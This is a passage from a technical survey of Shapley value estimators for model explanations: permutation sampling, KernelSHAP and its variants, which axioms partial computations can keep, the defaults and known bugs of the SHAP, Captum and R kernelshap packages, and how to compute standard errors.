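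To compare accuracy more generally, Mayer and Wüthrich used games in which $v(S)$ is the exponential of a sum of feature effects, so that all the features interact. With four features, paired KernelSHAP and paired permutations had similar errors for the same number of draws. With ten features, permutations were clearly more accurate per draw. But a KernelSHAP draw, a coalition and its complement, takes two evaluations, while a permutation draw, an order and its reverse, takes 20 by their count. After adjusting for this, KernelSHAP was more accurate for a given number of evaluations, which account for most of the running time with a large network.

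Olsen and Jullum work only on KernelSHAP because of its efficiency, while Mayer and Wüthrich lean towards permutation sampling because it gets the total of every separate block of features right. Permutation sampling is safer for checking whether a model ignores a feature, or whether two groups of features act separately, since its zeros and block totals contain no sampling error. Regression is usually better for ranking the main features with few model evaluations.

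Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmark supports the second recommendation for neural networks, though the networks predate 2025. They explained 30 predictions from DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and 30 from a vision transformer that classifies photographs. The games had 14 and 16 features, few enough for them to compute the exact Shapley values. The regression method was LeverageSHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP that changes the probabilities of drawing each coalition. The table gives mean squared errors in units of $10^{-5}$.

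| | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | Unbiased KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14 features) | 1,440 | 62 | 75 | 7.7 |
| Vision transformer (16 features) | 1,705 | 12 | 12 | 3.5 |

On six other tasks, all with tree models, LeverageSHAP's error was between a third and a sixteenth of permutation sampling's. Unbiased KernelSHAP did not beat permutation sampling on any of the eight tasks. However, mean squared error averages over all features, so a method can score well while giving every dummy feature a small non-zero attribution.

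## Which properties a partial computation can keep

Permutation sampling guarantees efficiency and the dummy property in every run, but not symmetry. KernelSHAP guarantees only efficiency. In general, an additive method cannot guarantee all three properties unless it evaluates every coalition.

### Why an additive shortcut must break a property

The result follows from Shapley's theorem and the coefficients in the Shapley formula.

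1. Only one additive rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property in every game, and that rule is the Shapley value.
2. The Shapley value depends on every coalition. If we collect the terms of the subset form, the value $v(S)$ of a coalition with $s$ features has the coefficient $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$ in the attribution of each feature inside $S$, and $-s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$ in the attribution of each feature outside it. Neither is ever zero.
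3. Take a procedure that always evaluates the same coalitions and always skips a coalition $T$. If we change $v(T)$ and nothing else, the procedure returns the same answer as before, but by step 2 the Shapley values change. The procedure is therefore wrong for at least one of the two games.
4. So the procedure is not the Shapley value. If it is additive, step 1 implies that it breaks efficiency, symmetry or the dummy property in some game.

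Once permutation sampling and KernelSHAP have drawn their coalitions, they are fixed procedures of this kind, so neither can satisfy all three properties in every run. The argument does not rule out satisfying them on average, because the average over all possible draws involves every coalition. It also does not apply to non-additive methods, such as adaptive samplers that choose later draws based on earlier outputs.

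We can't infer from the argument how badly a property fails. With 20 features, the value of one ten-feature coalition has a coefficient of about 1 in 1.8 million, so skipping it alone hardly matters. But there are 184,756 such coalitions, and skipping most of them can matter a great deal. The value of a single-feature coalition has a much larger coefficient, 1/20, in that feature's own attribution.

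### Restricting the games

Changing $v(T)$ alone, as in step 3, creates an interaction among all $d$ features. If we know the game has no interactions above order two, and there are at least three features, the changed game is ruled out and the argument no longer applies. This is how an order and its reverse can give exact Shapley values for such games while skipping most coalitions.

An even simpler procedure also works for games with only individual and pairwise effects, which is to average each feature's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last. Feature $i$ adds its own effect $a_i$ when it joins first, and $a_i$ plus all its joint effects with other features when it joins last. The mean is $a_i$ plus half of each of those joint effects, which is the feature's Shapley value. With 20 features this takes 42 evaluations, although the game has 20 individual effects and 190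 joint ones. The evaluations determine the sums that the Shapley values require, but not the whole game.

Allowing higher-order interactions requires more evaluations. *PolySHAP* adds a regression coefficient for each interaction the user chooses to include, then divides each fitted interaction equally among its features. Including every interaction up to order three gives 1,350 coefficients for 20 features, and the method needs more evaluations than coefficients. That is still far fewer than the 1,048,576 evaluations needed to cover every coalition, but the result is guaranteed to be exact only if the game has no larger interactions, which an incomplete set of evaluations cannot prove.

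*Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) reports that exact Shapley values are hard to compute even when the game is supermodular, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. It also cites a proof that any deterministic algorithm with a relative error of at most $1/(2n)$ for $n$ players needs a number of evaluations that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

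### Three shortcuts in the running example

The running example has an interaction of order three, so a shortcut has to give something up. Each procedure below breaks a different property.

| Procedure | Coalitions evaluated (of 16) | Result | Sum | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse | 8 | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 1 | symmetry |
| Mean of each feature's first-in and last-in contributions | 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.5 | efficiency |
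| KernelSHAP on all coalitions of size 1 and 3 | 10 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125) | 1 | dummy property |

For the first-in and last-in means, features 1, 2 and 3 each add 0 when they join first and 1 when they join last. Feature 4, the dummy, adds 0 in both cases. KernelSHAP uses the same ten values but constrains the attributions to sum to 1, which gives feature 4 a negative attribution.

The first procedure gives a random-order value. The second gives a semivalue, a weighted average of a feature's contributions in which the weights depend only on the size of the coalition it joins. Here half the weight is on the empty coalition and half on the coalition of all the other features. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) explains that semivalues satisfy symmetry and the dummy property but not, in general, efficiency, and that the Shapley value is both a random-order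 value and a semivalue.

Someone who only wants to rank features may not need efficiency. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) deliberately give it up in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, where they estimate a semivalue that puts extra weight on the smallest and largest coalitions. In their games, $v(S)$ is the performance of a model retrained on the features in $S$, and they judge a ranking by how much performance falls when they remove the top features and retrain. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. This is a reason not to treat closeness to the Shapley value as the only goal, at least for feature selection. The result doesn't help someone who wants to know how a particular prediction divides among its features.

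### Repairing the total

Attributions with the wrong sum can be corrected afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe a correction for separately sampled features called equal sharing, which divides the missing amount equally among the features. Suppose the true Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the estimates are (0.40, 0.45, 0). The estimates fall short by 0.15, so each feature gets another 0.05, which gives (0.45, 0.50, 0.05).

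The total squared error falls from 0.0125 to 0.005. As before, equal sharing can never move the list farther from the true values. *FastSHAP* (2021), which trains a network to predict Shapley values, proves this with Pythagoras' theorem. The correction is at right angles to the error that remains, so

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 = \|\hat\phi^{\text{new}} - \phi\|^2 + \frac{g^2}{d},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the required total and the estimated one. The squared error therefore falls by exactly $g^2/d$, which is 0.0075 here.

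That guarantee applies to the list of attributions as a whole, not to each one. Feature 3's attribution was correctly zero before the correction and is wrong afterwards. Equal sharing preserves additivity and the differences between attributions, so interchangeable features with equal estimates remain equal. However, it can change an attribution's sign or its rank by absolute size.

Proportional rescaling instead multiplies every estimate by the same number, so it preserves zeros and ties. In this example the factor is 1/0.85, which gives (0.471, 0.529, 0). Applied to the first-in and last-in means in the running example, it gives the exact Shapley values, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). In *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues trace the additive correction to Hammer and Holzman and the multiplicative one to Dubey and Shapley.

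Rescaling does not preserve additivity. Suppose we add a second game to the running example, worth 1 whenever feature 4 is present. Rescaling the first-in and last-in means gives exact values for each game separately, and these add up to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). For the combined game, the unscaled means are (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1), which sum to 2.5 instead of 2. Rescaling turns them into (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8). Feature 4 always adds 1, but its attribution falls to 0.8 because of an interaction among the other three features.

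Rescaling can also magnify errors when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. If the true values are (0.5, −0.4, 0) and the estimates are (0.5, −0.45, 0), the estimates sum to 0.05 instead of the required 0.1. Rescaling therefore doubles them to (1.0, −0.9, 0), which multiplies the squared error by 200. If the estimates sum to zero and the required total is not zero, no scaling factor can produce that total.

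This last case has a limit that applies even without additivity. With four features, no correction to the ten evaluations of coalitions of size 0, 1, 3 and 4 can satisfy both efficiency and the dummy property in every game. Suppose a game is worth 1 when at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 are present and 0 otherwise, so that feature 4 is a dummy. Every single feature is worth 0 and every set of three is worth 1. The same is true if the dummy is feature 1, 2 or 3 instead. A procedure that evaluates only coalitions of these sizes gets identical values in all four games, so it must return the same attributions for all of them. To satisfy the dummy property in each game, it would have to give every feature zero, but efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 1.

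A third repair, used in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024), gives larger corrections to features whose estimates have higher sampling variance. The paper notes that the SHAP software's sampling method does something similar. If the corrections are proportional to the estimated variances, a dummy with zero variance stays at zero. In the example above, with equal variances for features 1 and 2, the result is (0.475, 0.525, 0). But the variances are also estimated from the sample, so two interchangeable features can get different corrections by chance, and an important feature gets no correction if the sampler missed its rare effects.

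Another way to get the right total is to build it into the formula. *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods* introduced such a rule, called FESP. As Liu, Parilina and Zhao state it, for games with $v(\emptyset)=0$, feature $i$ gets

$$w\,v(\{i\}) - (1-w)\,v(D\setminus\{i\}),$$

with $w$ chosen to make the attributions sum to $v(D)$. The rule is efficient and symmetric, and it is cheap, with $2d+1$ evaluations. In the running example, however, $w$ has to be 2, and the attributions are (0, 0, 0, 1). All the credit goes to the dummy, because feature 4 is the only one whose removal leaves a coalition with a non-zero value.

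### Enumerating whole layers of coalitions

KernelSHAP breaks symmetry when its random sample treats interchangeable features differently. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023, presented at AAAI 2024) removes this randomness by evaluating complete layers of coalitions. Layer $i$ contains every coalition with exactly $i$ features present or exactly $i$ absent.

The KernelSHAP software enumerates some layers, but it switches to random sampling once a layer's weight is too low, even if the budget would cover that layer. With 15 features and 1,200 coalitions, it takes all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining layers. Kelodjou and colleagues' version, ST-SHAP, also takes all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. ST-SHAP involves no random sampling when the budget covers a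 whole number of layers exactly.

They tested KernelSHAP and ST-SHAP on eight tabular data sets with 12 to 57 features, using support vector machines, random forests, logistic regressions and small neural networks. For each of ten inputs per data set, they computed the explanation 20 times, keeping the four most important features each time. Their stability score is the number of features that appear in all 20 explanations divided by the number that appear in any of them. In one example with 200 coalitions, KernelSHAP scored 0.74. ST-SHAP necessarily scored 1.0 whenever the budget filled complete layers, and it was generally more stable than KernelSHAP at budgets in between. The number of coalitions needed to fill complete layers grows quickly, and the first three layers take 754 coalitions for 13 features and 61,826 for 57.

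Kelodjou and colleagues also measured fidelity, how well the fitted linear model reproduces the network's outputs on the sampled coalitions. Fidelity was similar for the two versions, and on the census income data both scored between 0.95 and 1.0. High fidelity is weak evidence that the Shapley estimates are accurate, because a regression can fit its own sample well and still return poor estimates. For example, the estimate (0, 0, 0, 1) in the previous section fitted all its sampled coalitions perfectly.

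Their comparison with exact Shapley values is more informative. It uses only layer 1, which takes $2d$ coalitions. The table gives mean results for the support vector machine (SVM), the random forest and the neural network, all pre-2025 models. A rank correlation of 1 means the approximate and exact values put the features in the same order. An $R^2$ of 1 means the attributions are identical, and an $R^2$ of 0 means the approximation is no better than giving every feature the same amount.

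| Data set | Rank correlation: SVM | Forest | Network | $R^2$: SVM | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Census income | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Dry beans | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Movies | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Credit cards | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

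Kelodjou and colleagues conclude that the rankings are almost the same and that the sizes are very similar in a majority of cases. The first claim is generous, since a rank correlation of 0.64 means that about 18% of feature pairs are in the wrong order. For the sizes, $R^2$ is at least 0.94 in eight of the 15 cases but about zero in two others. The median for the dry bean SVM is 0.51, so a few very poor explanations pull its mean down. Layer 1 is fast, taking 0.03 seconds per explanation for that SVM compared with 7.4 for the exact values. But users can't estimate its error by running it twice, because the error is the same every time.

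### Efficient, linear and symmetric values

Kelodjou and colleagues derive a formula for the layer 1 attributions. Each feature gets the mean of its first-in and last-in contributions, plus an equal share of the difference between the required total and the sum of these means. In the running example, the means (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) sum to 1/2 more than the required total, so the formula subtracts 1/8 from each, which gives the KernelSHAP result above.

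They prove efficiency, linearity and symmetry from the formula. They do not prove the dummy property, which fails in the running example. The error can be large. If a game with 20 features is worth 1 when ten particular features are all present and 0 otherwise, layer 1 gives each of those ten features 0.3 and each of the ten dummies −0.2, while the true values are 0.1 and 0.

Game theorists have a full description of the rules that are efficient, linear and symmetric. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, build them from a set of basic rules. For each size $s$ from 1 to $d-1$, one basic rule uses only the coalitions of size $s$ and the full coalition. One more rule divides the total equally. Every efficient, linear and symmetric rule is a weighted sum of these, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative.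 The Shapley value is the plain average of the $d-1$ rules for the different sizes. In the running example, they give:

| Coalition size | Attributions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2) |
| Average of all three | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |

The dummy gets zero only because its errors cancel across the coalition sizes. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a regression whose weights depend only on coalition size. In that formula, the Shapley kernel gives equal weight to every size included in full, so KernelSHAP on complete layers returns the plain average of the rules for the sizes it covers. Layer 1 averages the rows for sizes 1 and 3, which gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125). With 20 features, layer 1 averages two of the 19 rules, while three complete layers average six and require 2,700 coalitions.

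With any incomplete set of layers, the method still satisfies Shapley's other axioms, so by his theorem it must violate the dummy property in some game. However, Funaki and colleagues prove that each size-specific rule is exact in games without interactions, so dummies get zero in those games. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) treats the choice among efficient, linear and symmetric rules as a practical one, and cites earlier evidence that several of them agree on the most important features. Such agreement helps identify the main features, but it does not test whether dummy features get zero.

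### The estimators and their guarantees

The next table lists the guarantees for arbitrary games with a fixed value for each coalition. Adding the reverse of each sampled order, or the complement of each sampled coalition, does not change any entry.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling with shared orders | every run | on average | every run |
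| Separate draws for each feature | on average | on average | every run |
| Separate draws, gap shared equally | every run | on average | on average |
| KernelSHAP with random coalitions | every run | in the limit | in the limit |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | every run | on average | on average |
| KernelSHAP on complete layers | every run | every run | only with all layers |
| First-in and last-in mean | no | every run | every run |
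| The same, rescaled proportionally | unless the unscaled sum is zero | every run | every run |

Every method in the table except the last is additive if the games being compared share the same draws. Proportional rescaling comes closest to satisfying all three properties with few evaluations, but its attributions can still be far from the Shapley values. For example, suppose a game with four features is worth 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present or when features 1, 3 and 4 are all present, and 0 otherwise. The rescaled attributions are (1, 0, 0, 0), while the Shapley values are (7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12). Features 2, 3 and 4 are not dummies, but they receive zero attribution because each changes the output only when it is added to some, but not all, of the other features.

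## What common software does by default

The guarantees in the previous section hold for the textbook version of each estimator. Software packages add steps, and their default settings determine how many coalitions the estimate uses. SHAP is the Python package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, Captum is a library for PyTorch networks, and kernelshap (ModelOriented, 2025) is an R package. The table shows what their defaults do for a model with 12 features.

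| Function | Evaluations per prediction | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP KernelExplainer | 2,072 | every run | no | no guarantee |
| SHAP PermutationExplainer | 260 | every run | on average | every run |
| Captum KernelShap | 25 | within a tiny error | roughly, with many more samples | roughly, with many more samples |
| R kernelshap() | until precise enough | every run | in the limit | in the limit |
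| R permshap() | until precise enough | every run | on average | every run |

### The ten-feature limit in KernelExplainer

KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of Kernel SHAP, makes $2d + 2048$ evaluations by default for $d$ features, enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. With 12 features, the 2,072 evaluations cover about half of the 4,094 coalitions.

Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer has limited each explanation to ten features unless the user changes the `l1_reg` setting. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date that version to 5 March 2025 but do not list the new limit, which appears only in the function's documentation.

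The documentation describes the procedure as based on a "debiased lasso". A lasso is a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A debiased lasso uses the penalty only to choose the features, then estimates their coefficients in a second regression without the penalty. Red Hat's developer ticket *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo* lists least-angle regression among the selection methods in SHAP. Least-angle regression adds features one at a time, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the output, so it is easy to stop at ten features.

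The second regression must still satisfy the efficiency constraint, so the attributions of the ten chosen features sum to the full $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ and all other features get zero. Suppose a model averages 12 readings, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. The features are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/12, or about 0.083. KernelExplainer gives ten of them about 0.1 and the other two 0. Without the selection step, its answer would be exact because the game has no interactions.

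We can work out where the excluded features' contributions go. In the solution of the KernelSHAP regression, the difference between two coefficients depends only on $b_i - b_j$, and leaving other features out of the regression does not change that. If the program has evaluated every coalition, the chosen features therefore keep their true differences, and the constraint makes them absorb the excluded total in equal parts:

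$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\ \text{excluded}} \phi_j.$$

For the 12 readings this is $1/12 + 1/60 = 0.1$. The error grows with the number of features. With 100 interchangeable features, the true values are 0.01 each, but ten features get about 0.1 each and the other ninety get zero. If sampling noise ranks a dummy in the top ten, ahead of a feature with a small real effect, the dummy also gets a share.

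Under the old default, "auto", SHAP selected features only if it had evaluated less than 20% of the coalitions. The default budget stays above that threshold for up to 13 features. The documentation lists no such exception for the ten-feature limit. A tutorial for the Contextual AI library still shows the warning that an early version of SHAP printed about the coming change, from "a conditional use of AIC" to "simply" ten features. (AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is a rule that weighs a regression's fit against the number of features in it.)

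The limit of ten nonzero attributions applies even when KernelExplainer has evaluated every coalition, as it does by default with 11 features. If all 11 are interchangeable and their attributions sum to 1, ten get 0.1 and one gets 0, although the evaluations are sufficient to compute the correct value of 1/11 for each. Taking more samples does not fix this. One of SHAP's notebooks describes KernelExplainer as exact for small numbers of features, but the current default guarantees this only for up to ten.

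Not all other libraries have made this change. RAPIDS's GPU version of KernelExplainer still defaults to "auto", so for 12 features it can return a different list from SHAP's for the same model and data.

### What a zero can mean

A zero from KernelExplainer may mean that the feature is a dummy, that its contributions cancel, or that it was not among the ten features selected, and the output does not show which. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected feature could easily mistake an unselected feature for an ignored one.

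As with a single baseline, a feature gets zero attribution if its value matches every background row. KernelExplainer's `varying_groups` method finds the features whose values differ from the background. According to the SHAP documentation, PermutationExplainer saves computation by skipping evaluations in which a feature's value matches the background, which is common in data with many zeros. The zero attributions are correct for the game, but they can disappear if the user picks other background rows.

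A large background dataset can also lead users to change the game. The Contextual AI tutorial passes 891 background rows, and SHAP warns that this could be slow and suggests summarising them by clustering. With 12 features, 891 rows would mean about 1.85 million model runs for each prediction, so the advice is reasonable. But the cluster centres are new reference values, so the summarised game generally has different Shapley values from the original. Since version 0.52.0, from May 2026, SHAP also logs a message when it uses only a sample of the background rows it was given.

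### SHAP's permutation and sampling explainers

PermutationExplainer works in cycles. Each cycle goes through the features in a random order and then in reverse, so efficiency holds in every run. Unlike KernelExplainer, it does not select features, so dummy features get exactly zero and other features keep their own contributions.

PermutationExplainer's `shap_values` method runs ten cycles by default, each with $2(d+1)$ evaluations. For 12 features, that is an eighth of the evaluations KernelExplainer uses by default, and the estimates are noisy when interactions are large. In the running example, the difference between the attributions of features 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0.13 after ten cycles, even though the two features are interchangeable.

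Version 0.52.0 corrected how `shap_values` calculates the number of evaluations from the number of cycles. The same setting may therefore produce a different number of orders in earlier versions, which is a reason to record the version with the setting.

SamplingExplainer extends Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, which draws separate orders for each feature. The SHAP documentation recommends it for large background sets because it draws rows from the set instead of averaging over all of them. The documentation states that each row of attributions has the correct total, but doesn't explain how SamplingExplainer corrects the raw estimates. If it uses a variance-based correction like the one described in the previous section, features that don't affect the network's output keep attributions of zero.

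SHAP also has a general Explainer function that chooses an algorithm for the user. One of its options groups features into a hierarchy and returns Owen values, which are attributions for a game in which only certain coalitions can form. These are not the Shapley values of the original game, so readers cannot tell from "we used SHAP" which kind of values a table of attributions contains.

### Captum's 25 samples

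Captum's KernelShap function uses 25 samples by default, although its documentation gives the default as 50. The first two are the full and empty coalitions, and the other 23 are random. Captum does not pair the random coalitions with their complements.

Captum enforces the efficiency constraint approximately. It gives the full and empty coalitions a weight of 1,000,000 and every other sample a weight of 1, then runs an ordinary linear regression. In the running example, the sum of the attributions is typically off by about one millionth. The error grows with the number of samples because the large weight stays fixed, but with 10,000 samples it is still only about 0.0005, which is small enough to ignore.

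The small sample affects the other two properties much more. With 23 random coalitions in the running example, the large-sample formula from the section on regression gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 for feature 1, whose true value is 0.33, and about 0.13 for the dummy. A user who sees attributions of 0.15 for one feature and 0.2 for another can conclude almost nothing about which of them matters, even though this game has only four features.

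Unless the user groups the features, Captum treats every number in the input as a separate feature, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. But a linear regression on 25 samples can determine at most 25 numbers (the base value and 24 attributions). With more than 24 features, infinitely many lists of attributions fit the samples perfectly, and standard regression routines return the one with the smallest sum of squares.

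Suppose the only samples were the full and empty coalitions. The smallest list then gives every feature an equal share of the output. If we add one random coalition $S$, each feature in $S$ gets an equal share of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, and each feature outside it gets an equal share of $v(D) - v(S)$. With 23 random coalitions the division is finer, but two pixels masked in the same samples still get the same attribution, however differently the network treats them. A pixel that the network ignores gets a share like any other. The resulting heat map has the correct total and fits the samples perfectly, but most of its detail comes from the random draw.

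Captum's documentation recommends grouping the inputs into a small number of features, such as regions of an image. Its example divides a 4-by-4 image into four squares, and uses 200 samples when treating the 16 pixels separately. PnPXAI's *KernelShap*, a function in another explanation library for PyTorch networks, keeps the default of 25 samples but automatically groups pixels into regions of similar colour. With 25 samples, the regression has a unique solution only if the image has at most 24 regions, and even then the estimates are noisy.

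Captum also has a default game, which sets masked features to zero if the user specifies no baseline. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, zero is black, so black pixels get zero attribution, as described earlier, provided that each pixel is its own feature and the regression has enough samples.

### The weight error in the R package

For models with up to eight features, the R package's kernelshap() and permshap() functions evaluate every coalition by default instead of sampling, so all three properties should hold in every run. Previously, kernelshap() did not achieve this because it calculated the kernel weights incorrectly. ModelOriented fixed the error in version 0.9.0, released on 25 July 2025, with input from Mario Wüthrich and Ian Covert.

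The correct kernel gives the coalitions of size $s$ a combined weight proportional to $1/[s(d-s)]$, divided equally among the $\binom{d}{s}$ of them. The old code used the weight of one coalition as this combined weight, so it divided by $\binom{d}{s}$ twice. This gave far too much weight to the smallest and largest coalitions, because there are fewest of them.

In the running example, the old weights give (0.344, 0.344, 0.344, −0.031) even though the program evaluates all 16 coalitions. In a game with eight features that is worth 1 only when four particular features are all present, the old weights give each of those four 0.323 instead of the true 0.25, and each dummy −0.073 instead of 0. ModelOriented describes the differences as typically very small, which fits models with weak higher-order interactions but not this game.

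The wrong weights broke only the dummy property, so checking the sum of the attributions could not have found the error. The regression imposes the efficiency constraint, which makes the attributions sum correctly whatever the weights are. A test with two interchangeable features would also have passed, because the wrong weights still depended only on the size of a coalition and so treated such features alike. The package reported standard errors of zero in its exact mode because it had sampled nothing.

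Tests on models with no interactions above order two would also have missed the error. The old code correctly gave a coalition and its complement equal weights. Mayer and Wüthrich's proof for paired KernelSHAP shows that each such pair follows an exact additive relation in these models, and a regression recovers an exact relation whatever the weights. According to the changelog, the error had not affected these models.

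By the theorem behind KernelSHAP, exact KernelSHAP and exact permutation SHAP must agree. Users could see that kernelshap() and permshap() gave different results on models with larger interactions, which was evidence of a mistake, but the documentation treated the difference as a property of the method. Both ModelOriented's web page for the function and *Kernel SHAP*, the manual for version 0.7.1 (Mayer, 2025), described exact KernelSHAP as "only an approximation of (exact) permutation SHAP". Users who followed the documentation's advice to use permshap() for up to eight features avoided the error. Since the fix, the two functions give identical exact results, and the package now includes automatic tests against SHAP.

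The same error probably explains an older statement in the changelog, that coalitions of size 1 and $d-1$ receive "at least 75%" of the kernel's weight and those of size 1, 2, $d-2$ and $d-1$ receive at least 92%. With the old weights, the minimum shares are exactly 75% (with five or six features) and 92.3% (with seven). The correct kernel gives much smaller shares, such as 39% and 61% with ten features.

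With more than eight features, kernelshap() uses a hybrid method. For 9 to 16 features, it evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1, 2, $d-2$ and $d-1$, and samples the rest in complementary pairs. Above 16 features, it evaluates only sizes 1 and $d-1$ in full. The approach is still sound, but with ten features random sampling supplies 39% of the weight instead of less than 8%.

With more than eight features, the R functions kernelshap() and permshap() keep sampling until the largest standard error falls below a set fraction of the range of the attributions, or until they reach a maximum number of rounds. According to the documentation of *permshap*, that fraction is 0.5% for kernelshap() and 1% for permshap(), while SHAP's similar permutation method has no such stopping rule and doesn't report standard errors.

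If the user passes no background data, the R functions draw up to 200 rows at random from the data to be explained, so two runs may estimate the Shapley values of different games. Until version 0.9.1 (September 2025), setting the random seed did not prevent this, because the functions chose the background rows before the seed took effect.

### Settings to choose and to report

The most important change in KernelExplainer is to turn off the feature selection step when a model has more than ten features. Setting `l1_reg` to "num_features(12)" keeps all the features of a 12-feature model. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for a library that wraps SHAP's function, also lists 0 and False as values that disable the step. With selection off, raising `nsamples` to 4,094 covers every coalition of 12 features and makes the answer exact, using about twice the default number of samples. A user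 who wants a short explanation can still compute all the attributions and show the ten largest, with a line for the sum of the rest, without changing what each displayed number means.

In Captum, it is better to group the input with a feature mask and set `n_samples` far above the number of groups. Neither Captum nor shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, pairs coalitions with their complements by default in KernelSHAP. Shapiq has a setting for this, which usually improves accuracy without extra computation. In R, users can set `exact = TRUE` beyond eight features if the model is fast enough. ModelOriented advises against this above ten features, because explaining one prediction with ten features and 200 background rows already takes about 204,000 model runs.

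To reproduce or judge an attribution, a reader needs to know the package, its version, the function name, the number of evaluations, the random seed and any feature selection. The reader also needs to know how the game was defined, including the background rows and how the user chose them, any grouping of features, and whether the output is a probability or a log-odds score. The version matters because the same line of Python can give different attributions in SHAP 0.46 and 0.47 when a model has more than ten features. In R, results from kernelshap() before version 0.9.0 are worth recomputing if the model may contain interactions among three or more features.

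## Error bars, sample budgets and newer estimators

Readers need to know how far an estimate is likely to be from the exact Shapley values, as well as the settings needed to repeat it. The standard error measures this likely distance. It is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repeated runs, and a program can usually calculate it from a single run without extra model evaluations.

### Standard errors for permutation sampling

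Each sampled order gives one list of contributions, and the estimate is the average of $m$ such lists. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed around its expected value, which here is the Shapley value. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s contributions across the sampled orders, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt m},$$

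and the range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate contains the exact value in about 95% of runs.

Suppose that we sample 100 orders in the running example, and the last of the three essential features to join is feature 1 in 38 orders, feature 2 in 29 and feature 3 in 33. The estimate is (0.38, 0.29, 0.33, 0). The standard error for feature 1 is 0.049, so its 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.48 and contains the true value of 1/3.

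With reversed pairs, the program should average the two lists in each pair and treat each average as one draw when it computes the standard error. In the game that returns 1 for an odd number of features, an order and its reverse give identical contributions, so counting them as two independent draws would make the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

Feature 4 has a standard error of zero, which is correct because it is a dummy. But a feature that rarely has an effect can also have a standard error of zero if it has no effect in the sampled orders. When a feature has no effect in any of $m$ sampled orders, we can be 95% confident that it has an effect in fewer than about $3/m$ of all orders. With 100 sampled orders and a model output between 0 and 1, its attribution is then at most 0.03 in either direction.

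### Comparing two features

In the run above, feature 1 has a larger attribution than feature 2. To judge whether this order is real, we need the standard error of the difference, which depends on how the two errors are related:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_i, \hat\phi_j).$$

The simplest method is to subtract one feature's contribution from the other's in each order, then compute the mean and standard error of the differences. Here the difference is 1 in 38 orders, −1 in 29 and 0 in 33, which gives a mean of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.082. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.25 and includes zero, so the sample is not enough to tell which feature has the larger Shapley value.

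Treating the two errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.067 for the difference, which is too small. In this game only one feature gets the credit in each order, so an overestimate for one tends to go with an underestimate for another. Assuming independence can also make the standard error too large. If features 1 and 2 each interact only with feature 3, both contributions depend on whether feature 3 has already joined, so their errors partly cancel in the difference.

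Comparing many pairs of features produces false orderings by chance. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and if all the features were interchangeable, nine or ten pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level. Requiring a difference of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the chance of any false ordering below about 5%.

### Standard errors for KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee derive the covariance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which uses the exact matrix $A$ and takes only $b$ from the sample. For $n$ draws it is

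$$\frac1n\,C\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(Z\,v(Z)\right)C^\top,$$

where the matrix $C$ converts an error in $b$ into the resulting error in the attributions. All the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are equal, so $C$ is simply $2H$ times the operation of subtracting the average from a list, where $H = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{d-1}$ as before. For the difference between two features, this gives

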